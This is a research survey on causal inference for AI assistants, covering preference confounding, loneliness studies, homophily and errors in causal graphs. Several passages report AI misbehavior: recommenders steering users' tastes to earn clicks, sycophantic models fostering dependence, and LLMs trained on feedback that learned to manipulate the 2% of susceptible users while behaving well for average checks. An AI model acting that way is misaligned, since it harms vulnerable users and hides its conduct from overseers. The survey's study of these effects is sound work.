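In most products, the people who judge the answers also wrote the questions. Suppose nurses make up half of an assistant's users but write 80% of its questions about drugs. Nurses pick the technical answer 90% of the time, and other users pick it 20% of the time. In the log, technical answers win 76% of comparisons on drug questions. If the developer assigned these questions to users at random, technical answers would win 55%. A reward model trained on this log without information about who is asking will favor a technical answer even when the user is a worried parent.

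Being a nurse can affect both what someone asks and what they choose, which makes it a hidden common cause. A single user's circumstances can also be a hidden common cause. Someone who asks about work mainly when rushed may pick short answers because they are rushed, and the assistant may conclude that they like short answers about work.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say they are the first to address this kind of confounding in preference learning explicitly. Their experiment used a public dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups had also written different kinds of prompts. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels showing which answer would win under the other aim, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the prompt matched the judge's aim. They compared three models, all of which received the aim as an input:

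- The basic model processed the aim together with the text.
- The two-headed model first summarized the text without knowing the aim, then scored it separately for each aim.
- The adversarial model also learned to remove from the summary any clue to the judge's aim.

The table shows their accuracy when the prompt did not match the aim.

| Matching prompts in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
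|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helped when the training data included some mismatched prompts, but it could not make up for having none. When all the training prompts matched, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched prompts, although they scored 64% to 68% on matching ones. A real assistant would face a harder problem because it would also have to infer the user's aim.

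Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want developers to intervene when they collect data. A developer can generate two answers that differ in one feature and ask which the user prefers. In the earlier example, the developer would pad an answer without changing its content. If length has no effect, the user should pick the padded version about half the time, usually between 40 and 60 times in 100 such pairs. They also suggest asking people for their reasons and choosing questions where the model is least certain. All this requires a language model that can change one feature and leave the others alone, which is difficult because a longer answer usually says more.

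### What people say they want and what they reward

An assistant could ask what the user values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's stated values with their ratings of model answers in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then talked with several language models and rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt. The analysis covered 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compared answers within each conversation, so differences between people or prompts could not produce any associations it found.

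Length, which the survey had not covered, had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The difference was 3.7 points for similarity to the prompt, 1.9 for lists and headings, and −2.1 for refusals and disclaimers.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. When they measured attributes with simple text measures, such as counting cautious phrases for safety, the average effect of a higher priority was 0.09 points, indistinguishable from zero. When they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, the effect was 0.93 points. Most of the text measures were poor substitutes for what people meant, so the weak result does not show that people misjudge their own priorities.

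Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Participants' rankings of the seven abstract attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

None of this establishes that length causes higher ratings. At least three explanations are possible:

- People may like long answers for their own sake.
- Length may make an answer seem more informative.
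- Longer answers may contain more useful content, which people reward.

Padding would raise ratings under the first two explanations but not the third. The researchers controlled for the prompt, the model, screen position and the other measured features, but they could not control for factual correctness because they had no independent measure of it. The same caution applies to lists and headings.

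The study also shows that a short history reveals little about one person. Participants did seem to differ consistently in how much they rewarded length. But the median participant had six conversations, and when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Adding personal information improved predictions of which answer a participant would rate higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points.

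### Finding and removing misleading features

A developer can look for misleading features before training on the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that does not need a list of candidates:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that here describes each difference using about four of 32 features.
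3. Have a language model read pairs with high values of a feature and describe it in words.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning at equal length.

The first three steps show which preferences the data could reveal. If both answers in every pair take the same stance on religion, people's choices can't reveal a preference about it. The last step shows which features predict the choices. On average across seven datasets, predictions based on these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

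In one dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though three quarters of the judges described their politics as center or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize answers that discuss sustainability even when a user asks about it.

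In data from LMArena, a public site where users compare models, responses that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs of responses where refusal was the strongest feature. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46% on a safety test, compared with 9% for one trained on the original data and 25% for guessing. The researchers note that the features may not cause people's choices, but a model can learn them anyway.

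In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove unwanted features with a mathematical guarantee. They assume that hidden features generate the text, and that the developer can record a signal of the unwanted ones, such as length. If changes in this signal shift the unwanted features enough, a model that matches the joint distribution of text and signal can recover the features that are independent of the signal. The reward model then uses only those features.

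In one experiment, researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied how closely the phrase was tied to correctness in the test data. Their method's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model's fell to 47%. In another experiment, product reviews that mentioned color were positive in the training data and those that mentioned size were negative. The lowest accuracy was 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary reward model.

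The guarantee has a drawback in the earlier example, where accuracy is correlated with length. Accuracy is therefore not independent of the signal, so the method may discard it. The mathematics does not identify which of two correlated features the user cares about.

Ng and colleagues also prove a version that uses several judges and needs no signal. The model can recover the features that all judges share if each judge's reward is a weighted sum of features and some further conditions hold. The shared features are the relevant ones only if every judge responds to all the relevant features and no irrelevant feature sways every judge. If all the judges like confident prose, for example, the method will treat confidence as relevant. The method also does not apply to an assistant that learns from one user.

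### Separating wants from mistakes

Even a perfect model of what causes someone's choices may not show what they want, because people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors, but an observer can learn only the combination of the two from behavior.

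Suppose a user can chat late or go to sleep, and chats every night. At least three descriptions fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To chat | Picks what they want | Chats |
| To sleep | Picks the opposite of what they want | Chats |
| Neither more than the other | Chats regardless | Chats |

The assistant should keep chatting if the first description is true and stop if the second is. Observing the same behavior on more nights cannot show which description is true, since all three predict it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behavior, because for any reward they can define a planner that ignores it and produces the observed actions. They conclude that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some compatible reward.

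Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for "wants sleep and picks the opposite" is only two minus signs longer than one for "wants to chat and picks what they want". The same change can be made to a description of a person's whole life, so preferring simplicity cannot rule out that somebody wants the opposite of everything they seem to want.

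They also conjecture that a reasonable description of a person is more complex than absurd ones, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits. This part of their case is weaker. One critic objected that a reasonable description could be complex and still be the simplest way to generate the person's behavior. The critic added that the same reasoning would undermine the use of simplicity in physics, where nobody thinks it useless. Even if the critic is right about the absurd descriptions, the reversed description is still almost as simple as the reasonable one.

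The usual answer is to make an assumption about human error. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, treats mistakes as random and less likely when the difference in reward is larger. If a user chats late on 80% of nights, the formula estimates that the reward for chatting is 1.39 points higher than the reward for sleeping. If the user wants to sleep but keeps giving in, this estimate is wrong, and data from more nights will make it more precise without correcting it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of decisions is wrong, the inferred reward may not be the person's own.

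Other researchers model particular errors, such as planning only a short way ahead, or try to learn the errors from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). A known error can even make preferences easier to learn. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of this work assumes that how people choose stays the same over time, whereas an assistant may change it.

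Richer evidence about a person's choices helps if the system has some assumption about the errors that person makes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing someone in sufficiently varied environments lets an inferred reward carry over to new ones, even if the reward is not fully determined. Without an assumption about errors, variety is not enough. Suppose a user sets their phone each morning to block chats after 11 p.m., then overrides the block at night. This behavior fits a user who wants to sleep and gives in to temptation, as most people would conclude, but it also fits a user who wants to chat and sets the block out of misplaced guilt.

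To choose between these explanations, the assistant needs a rule such as "trust decisions made in the morning over those made at night". Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them because people often agree about one another's mistakes. The assistant can ask the user which rule to follow, but it then has to assume that the answer is sincere and that the user would give the same answer at night.

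## Learning how an assistant affects its user and the people around them

Asking users what they want is less informative if months of using an assistant have already changed their answer. An assistant's causal graph therefore needs arrows from its own behavior to the user's moods, habits and tastes. It also needs arrows between people, since a user who stops calling friends affects those friends too. The most direct evidence on these effects comes from studies of loneliness.

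### Three graphs for one correlation

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. At least three causal graphs fit this:

- **AI companionship → loneliness:** users might chat through evenings that they would otherwise have spent with friends.
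- **Loneliness → AI companionship:** people with nobody to talk to might turn to a chatbot.
- **AI companionship ← moving to a new town → loneliness:** the move might cause both.

The graphs make different predictions about interventions.

| Graph | If people lose the AI companion | If people become less lonely for some other reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI companionship → loneliness | Loneliness falls | AI companionship stays the same |
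| Loneliness → AI companionship | Loneliness stays the same | AI companionship falls |
| AI companionship ← moving → loneliness | Loneliness stays the same | AI companionship stays the same |

The Gallup researchers say their findings cannot determine which explanation is right. Several may be true at once, in which case a company that withdrew its AI companion would reduce loneliness by less than the survey suggests.

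### Asking the same people again

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of respondents in each round said they had used chatbots socially.

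With a single question about emotional isolation, the study supports an effect in both directions. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026) reports Dunn's explanation that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which chatbots would change only slowly.

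Knowing which change came first rules out some explanations that a single survey leaves open, but a hidden common cause could still produce both changes. For example, an illness that worsens over several months could lead someone to use a chatbot first and leave them isolated later. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events to check for such causes. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they do not explain the link. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

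### Trials that compare kinds of chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier at the end than those assigned open-ended ones. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialized less.

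Only the differences between the assigned groups have a clear causal meaning. Participants chose how long to chat, so the finding about heavy users is consistent with all three graphs, as is the Gallup survey.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants as a whole were less lonely at the end and socialized less. The chatbot may have caused both changes, but so may the time of year or the attention that comes with being in a study. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) describes a week-long experiment in which loneliness fell after each session with a chatbot, but it also fell over the week in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring.

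The companion paper also reports that voice users were less lonely than text users after controlling for time spent. This adjustment can make a voice seem to reduce loneliness when it has no effect. Suppose that a voice and loneliness each make people chat longer, but the voice doesn't affect loneliness. Time spent is then a collider. Among people who chatted for an hour, some voice users did so because of the voice, while text users had another reason, such as loneliness. The voice users would therefore be less lonely on average.

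### Adding a chatbot

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, since the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to Sam.

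Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The chatting group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, showed more signs of depression and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants, split evenly between the two groups, and that the chatting group spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget and colleagues had registered the design in January 2026, in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, and included real-life contact among the outcomes.

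These results support a causal link from AI companionship to loneliness, but participants in the French intervention also dwelt on personal matters every day, which might itself make people feel lonelier. A third group that wrote about such matters in a diary would help separate the two effects. The Canadian trial found no difference in loneliness between its journal and chatbot groups, but it was much smaller and lasted half as long.

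### Taking AI away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Few participants used AI mainly for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of conversation topics.

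Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. If loneliness follows a normal distribution, a drop of that size moves an average user from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported, and worked about as many hours as the control group. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered again.

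This is good evidence for an arrow from general AI use to loneliness, with some weaknesses:

- **Dropouts:** 86% of the 14-day group completed the last survey of the trial, but only 74% of the control group did. Suppose that the extra control participants who left had stayed. By a rough calculation, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the other control participants to erase the effect. That is possible but would be a large difference.
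- **Self-reports:** participants knew how long they had gone without AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected.
- **Compliance:** about 19% of those who finished the 14-day version had used AI at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller.
- **Who took part:** everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI use replaces contact with people, which leads to loneliness. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only about 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. In a statistical analysis, socializing in the first week accounted for a drop in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social life for a drop of 0.054. The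 researchers randomized access to AI but not socializing, so a hidden common cause could still explain the link between socializing and loneliness. For example, someone whose mood improved for another reason might both go out more and feel less lonely.

### What an assistant would conclude from its own log

An assistant that asks users how they feel after each chat would get more favorable results. The Canadian students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, and the French participants rated their AI conversations as pleasant. A causal model in which chatting improves mood may therefore be correct. But the rise in loneliness in France took weeks to appear, and part of it happened at dinner tables, which the assistant does not observe. If the assistant treated mood after a chat as a measure of how the user's life was going, it would recommend more chatting.

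A single node for "AI use" can also combine effects that work in opposite directions. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial in which people who needed to have a difficult conversation were more likely to have it if they prepared with an AI than if they used one for something irrelevant. The effects may depend on the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. An assistant should record the purpose of each conversation and not assume that an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation applies to its own user.

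### Friends who act alike

Friends often behave alike, partly because people befriend those who are already like them, which sociologists call homophily. An assistant that knows several friends may mistake this similarity for evidence that they influence one another.

Suppose half of a company's users are night owls, who chat late on 60% of nights, and half are early risers, who do so on 20%. In 80% of friendships, both friends are the same type. Users don't influence each other, and given a user's type, each night is independent of the last. The table shows how often a user chats late on Tuesday.

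| | Friend chatted late on Monday | Friend did not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Users who chatted late on Monday themselves | 54% | 47% | 7 points |
| Users who did not | 39% | 30% | 9 points |

The friend's chat came first, so the gap looks like influence. But stopping the friend from chatting on Monday would change nothing on Tuesday. The gap arises because friendship is a collider:

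friend's Monday chat ← friend's type → friendship ← user's type → user's Tuesday chat

An analyst who studies only pairs of friends has selected on friendship, so one friend's type predicts the other's. Controlling for the user's own behavior on Monday helps only slightly, because one night's behavior is weak evidence of someone's type.

Shalizi and Thomas (2011) made this argument in general form in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. If an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, data on friends' behavior cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. One solution is to record either the traits that drive the friendships or those that drive the behavior, so that nothing unmeasured connects the two friends. In the example, a month of each user's own chats would nearly suffice,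 since it reveals almost everyone's type.

Shalizi and Thomas also showed that a popular shortcut for detecting social influence can find influence where there is none. Suppose Ana names Ben as a friend, but Ben does not name Ana. If Ben's behavior predicts Ana's better than Ana's predicts Ben's, researchers may take this as evidence that Ben influences Ana. Shalizi and Thomas built simple models in which the same asymmetry appears without any influence. They also showed that the reverse error is possible. When people merely copy their friends, a lasting trait can appear to cause their choices. An assistant could similarly attribute a habit to a user's personality when the user picked it up from friends.

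### How large the error is

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how a mobile service spread through a network of 27.4 million Yahoo users, in *Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks*. To estimate how much friends influenced adoption, they used records of demographics and online behavior to match each user whose friend had adopted the service with a similar user whose friends had not. Earlier methods overstated influence by 300% to 700% compared with this estimate, and similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Matching accounts only for recorded similarities, so the true influence may have been smaller still.

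In *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects* (2017), Eckles and Bakshy studied whether people on Facebook share a link because a friend has shared it. They measured the true effect using an experiment in which Facebook randomly withheld some friends' posts, then tried to recover the same effect from non-randomized data.

- With no adjustment, the estimate was 320% too high, or about 4.2 times the true effect.
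- Adjusting for common variables such as demographics barely helped.
- Adjusting for how often people had done closely related things before removed 91% of the bias.
- Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviors removed over 97%, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment.

If an estimate starts 320% too high, removing 91% of the bias leaves it about 29% too high, and removing 97% leaves it about 10% too high. This is encouraging for assistants with long records of their users' behavior. But a user who has just moved or started a first job has no history of closely related behavior, and Eckles and Bakshy warn that bias is harder to remove for rare or new behaviors.

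Results from advertising are less encouraging. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared estimates from two methods with the results of 663 randomized experiments on Facebook. Both methods could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user. One, double machine learning, predicts who sees an advertisement and who responds, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related. The other matches people who saw the advertisement with people who were about as likely to see it but didn't. The table gives the median increase in each outcome.

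| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late steps, the better method's median was still nearly five times the experimental one, probably because Facebook's system uses signals that change from moment to moment to show advertisements to people it predicts will respond. An assistant that suggests a walk when the user seems ready for one will overestimate its effect in the same way.

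### When changing the user pays

An assistant can also affect what a user wants. Suppose a recommender earns a point for every video the user clicks on. The user clicks on 50% of cooking videos. At first they click on only 30% of angry political clips, but after ten of these they develop a taste for them and click on 70%.

| Videos shown | Clicks if all are cooking | Clicks if all are political |
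|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 66 |

A recommender that maximizes only the next click will show cooking videos to a user who already likes them. One that plans more than 20 videos ahead can get more clicks by changing the user's taste, even though nobody asked it to. This strategy works because recommendations affect preferences, so a more accurate model of the user can make the problem worse.

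Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate such changes before anyone deploys the recommender:

1. Train a neural network on users' past recommendations and choices to predict what they will choose next. To do this well, it has to track how preferences change.
2. Use it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.
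3. Compare this with a development that the designers consider safe, such as how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.
4. Train the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the safe development.

In the simulations, the network did well at estimating users' preferences and how those preferences would respond to new recommenders. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement manipulated the simulated users, and the penalty prevented this while keeping much of the engagement. Nobody can check such estimates for real users. Their logs also reflect the influence of earlier recommenders, so how their preferences would develop "naturally" is itself a causal estimate. If users who saw political clips were already becoming interested in politics, the network may wrongly attribute their interest to the clips.

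Later work found a similar incentive in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. When only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked average behavior would probably miss the manipulation.

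*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which human participants discussed conflicts with other people, in one experiment a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore reward the assistant for an effect that also harms someone who never used it.

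### Effects on people outside the graph

Most causal estimates assume that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. Statisticians call this kind of dependence "interference", and it can lead even a randomized trial to produce misleading results.

Suppose 100 users want one of 20 early appointments at a clinic. Without help, each has a 20% chance. A developer gives 50 randomly chosen users an assistant that books quickly, and they get 16 appointments while the other 50 users get 4. The trial shows success rates of 32% and 8%, an apparent benefit of 24 percentage points. But if the developer gives the assistant to all 100 users, the success rate returns to 20% because there are still only 20 appointments. The trial correctly measured the advantage of having the assistant while others lack it, but the causal graph for each user lacked an arrow from other people's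 assistants to that user's appointment.

Interference can also hide benefits. When participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial called a relative instead of asking ChatGPT, the relative gained some company too, but the data did not include the relative. Because the participants' friends could still use AI, we can't learn from the trial how lonely people would be if everyone gave it up. The effect might be larger, since more friends would have a reason to call.

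In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. No real users took part, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a household or a workplace. One possible reason for the result, illustrated by the clinic, is that an agent serving one person gains by booking first, while a shared agent gains nothing by moving an appointment from one of its users to another. The shared agent could instead give the early appointments to the users who need them most, but it would need a causal model of what the appointment does for each of them.

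## What happens when an assistant acts on a reversed arrow

A reversed arrow between late chats and trouble sleeping does no harm while the assistant only makes predictions, because both directions give a 60% chance of trouble sleeping on a night with a late chat. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that any graph in the true graph's Markov equivalence class predicts equally well. But when the assistant chooses an action, it can get the effects of some interventions wrong unless its graph is identical to the true one.

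### What refusing to chat is worth

Refusing late chats cuts the share of bad nights from 36% to 20% if the chats cause trouble sleeping, but leaves it at 36% if trouble sleeping causes the chats. Suppose avoiding a bad night is worth 100 points to the user, and the restriction takes away 4 points a night.

| True graph | Benefit per night | Cost per night | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chat → trouble sleeping | 16 | 4 | +12 |
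| Trouble sleeping → late chat | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If p is the probability that late chats cause trouble sleeping, the expected gain from refusing is 12p − 4(1 − p), or 16p − 4. This is positive when p is above 25%.

The threshold is low because leaving a harmful chat in place loses 12 points a night, three times as much as removing a harmless one. If there is a 30% probability that the chats are harmful, the assistant should refuse to chat even though they are probably harmless.

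In the street-noise example, the estimate of p from 200 nights of data is about 20%. At that value, with the payoffs above, refusing would lose 0.8 points a night on average. Yet PC drew the arrow from late chats to trouble sleeping in about 60% of the 200-night samples.

If stress causes both late chats and trouble sleeping, refusing to chat also leaves bad nights at 36%. The assistant therefore has to weigh p, the probability that late chats cause the trouble sleeping, against the combined probability of a reversed arrow and a hidden common cause. If it thinks all three explanations are equally likely, p is 33%, which is still high enough for it to act.

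The threshold rises if late chats help a user who can't sleep. If trouble sleeping causes late chats, the user both chats late and sleeps badly on 240 of the 1,000 nights. If each of those chats is worth an extra h points, refusing loses 4 + 0.24h points a night when the arrow is reversed, and the threshold becomes (4 + 0.24h) / (16 + 0.24h).

| Extra value of a chat on a bad night | Cost per night if the arrow is reversed | Probability needed to refuse |
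|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 25 | 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 16 | 57% |
| 100 | 28 | 70% |

An assistant that puts p at 33% should refuse in the first row and keep chatting in the others. If it has misread how much the user values the company, it will apply the wrong threshold even if its estimate of p is right.

### Surplus, missing and reversed arrows

Suppose stress causes both late chats and trouble sleeping. The assistant has recorded stress, but its graph also has an extra arrow from late chats to trouble sleeping. It therefore estimates the share of bad nights separately for nights with and without a late chat. After days with the same stress level, the two shares are equal, at 68% for stressful days and 4% for calm ones, so the fitted model shows no effect of late chats on sleep. The extra arrow does make the estimates less precise. The estimate for calm days with a late chat uses 50 nights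 instead of 500, which raises its standard error from 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points. More data will reduce this error.

Suppose that late chats do cause trouble sleeping, but the arrow in the graph is missing or reversed. The graph then predicts that refusing to chat will leave bad nights at 36%, when they would actually fall to 20%. Data from ten times as many nights would make the 36% estimate more precise, but the prediction would still be 16 percentage points too high.

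The table can reveal a missing arrow, because the graph implies that late chats and trouble sleeping are unrelated and the table shows otherwise. A reversed arrow is harder to detect because it fits the table perfectly. It also leads to a second false prediction, that curing the sleep problem would cut late chats from 40% of nights to 25%.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, rank the errors the same way. Their system chooses experiments to measure the strengths of the arrows in a graph it takes as given. They argue that it can learn to ignore an extra cause, while a missing cause keeps its prediction error from falling below a certain level. They consider a reversed arrow the most damaging because the system then uses an effect to predict its cause, which no choice of experiments can fix. They did not complete the experiment that would have measured how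 much damage each error does.

Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models*, tested a learner that tries interventions one at a time to find the one that moves the average state of a system to a target. They simulated graphs with five variables, where the best intervention acted on three of them, and gave the learner graphs with missing, surplus or reversed arrows. After ten steps, its error was larger when more arrows were missing or reversed, while surplus arrows increased the error relatively little. The learner received the results of its interventions in every case but had to fit them to the graph it was given, so it could shrink a surplus arrow's effect to zero but couldn't add a missing arrow.

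A larger set of experiments does not show this ranking. In *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, Huang, Le and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that use a causal graph to decide which interventions to try. They added, deleted or reversed one arrow in the graph, left the simulated system unchanged, and compared each score with the score under the correct graph. The six methods, eight tasks, three budgets and two ways of scoring gave 288 comparisons for each type of error.

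| Change to the graph | Score fell | Score rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow added | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Arrow deleted | 53% | 26% | 20% |
| Arrow reversed | 54% | 26% | 20% |

The table shows how often scores fell but not how far, so reversed arrows could still lower scores by more. The comparison is also noisy, because the runs with wrong graphs were separate from the main ones. On one task with a budget of 100 trials, a method that never reads the graph scored 0.346 in the main runs and 0.232 in the wrong-graph runs. On the same task, the original causal method's score fell sharply, from 0.810 to 0.288, after a single surplus arrow.

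Huang and colleagues attribute the improved scores to the short search. A wrong graph can, by chance, weaken an overconfident starting belief or steer the search toward a good intervention. The scores are also based on the best intervention tried so far, so a method can score well by finding a good action that its graph did not predict. An assistant that acts on its graph without checking the result does not have these advantages.

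Surplus arrows can also do lasting damage when hidden common causes exist. *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for an action's effect when an unmeasured variable may influence both the action and the outcome. It narrows the range with instruments, which are variables that affect the action and reach the outcome only through it. Server outages could be an instrument for late chats, since they prevent chats and should not otherwise affect sleep. A surplus arrow from outages to trouble sleeping would rule them out as an instrument.

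In their simulation, the true graph had two instruments. The effects are changes in the probability of the outcome.

| Graph | Effects that fit the data | Effects that more data would probably not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One surplus arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two surplus arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

With the true graph, every effect that fits the data is positive, so the assistant can act. Adding one extra arrow widens the range of possible effects so much that the assistant can't tell whether the action helps or harms, and more observational data would probably not settle the question. The wider range still contains the correct one, so the extra arrow makes the assistant too cautious but doesn't point it in the wrong direction. Rahman and colleagues did not test missing or reversed arrows.

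### Two ways to count errors

Researchers often grade a learned graph by its structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. Some programs count a reversal as two changes, but most count it as one, so a harmful reversed arrow adds the same amount to the distance as a harmless extra arrow.

The structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a learned graph would wrongly predict, even with unlimited data, how setting the first variable affects the second. To make each prediction, an analyst holds fixed the variables that the graph shows as direct causes of the first. With n variables, there are n(n − 1) pairs to check.

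Suppose that trouble sleeping causes both late chats and tiredness. One learned graph adds an arrow from late chat to tiredness. Another reverses an arrow, giving late chat → trouble sleeping → tiredness. Both are at a Hamming distance of 1 from the true graph.

| Effect of setting | True graph | Surplus arrow | Reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chat on trouble sleeping | None | None | **Some** |
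| Late chat on tiredness | None | None | **Some** |
| Trouble sleeping on late chat | Some | Some | **None** |
| Trouble sleeping on tiredness | Some | Some | Some |
| Tiredness on late chat | None | None | None |
| Tiredness on trouble sleeping | None | None | None |

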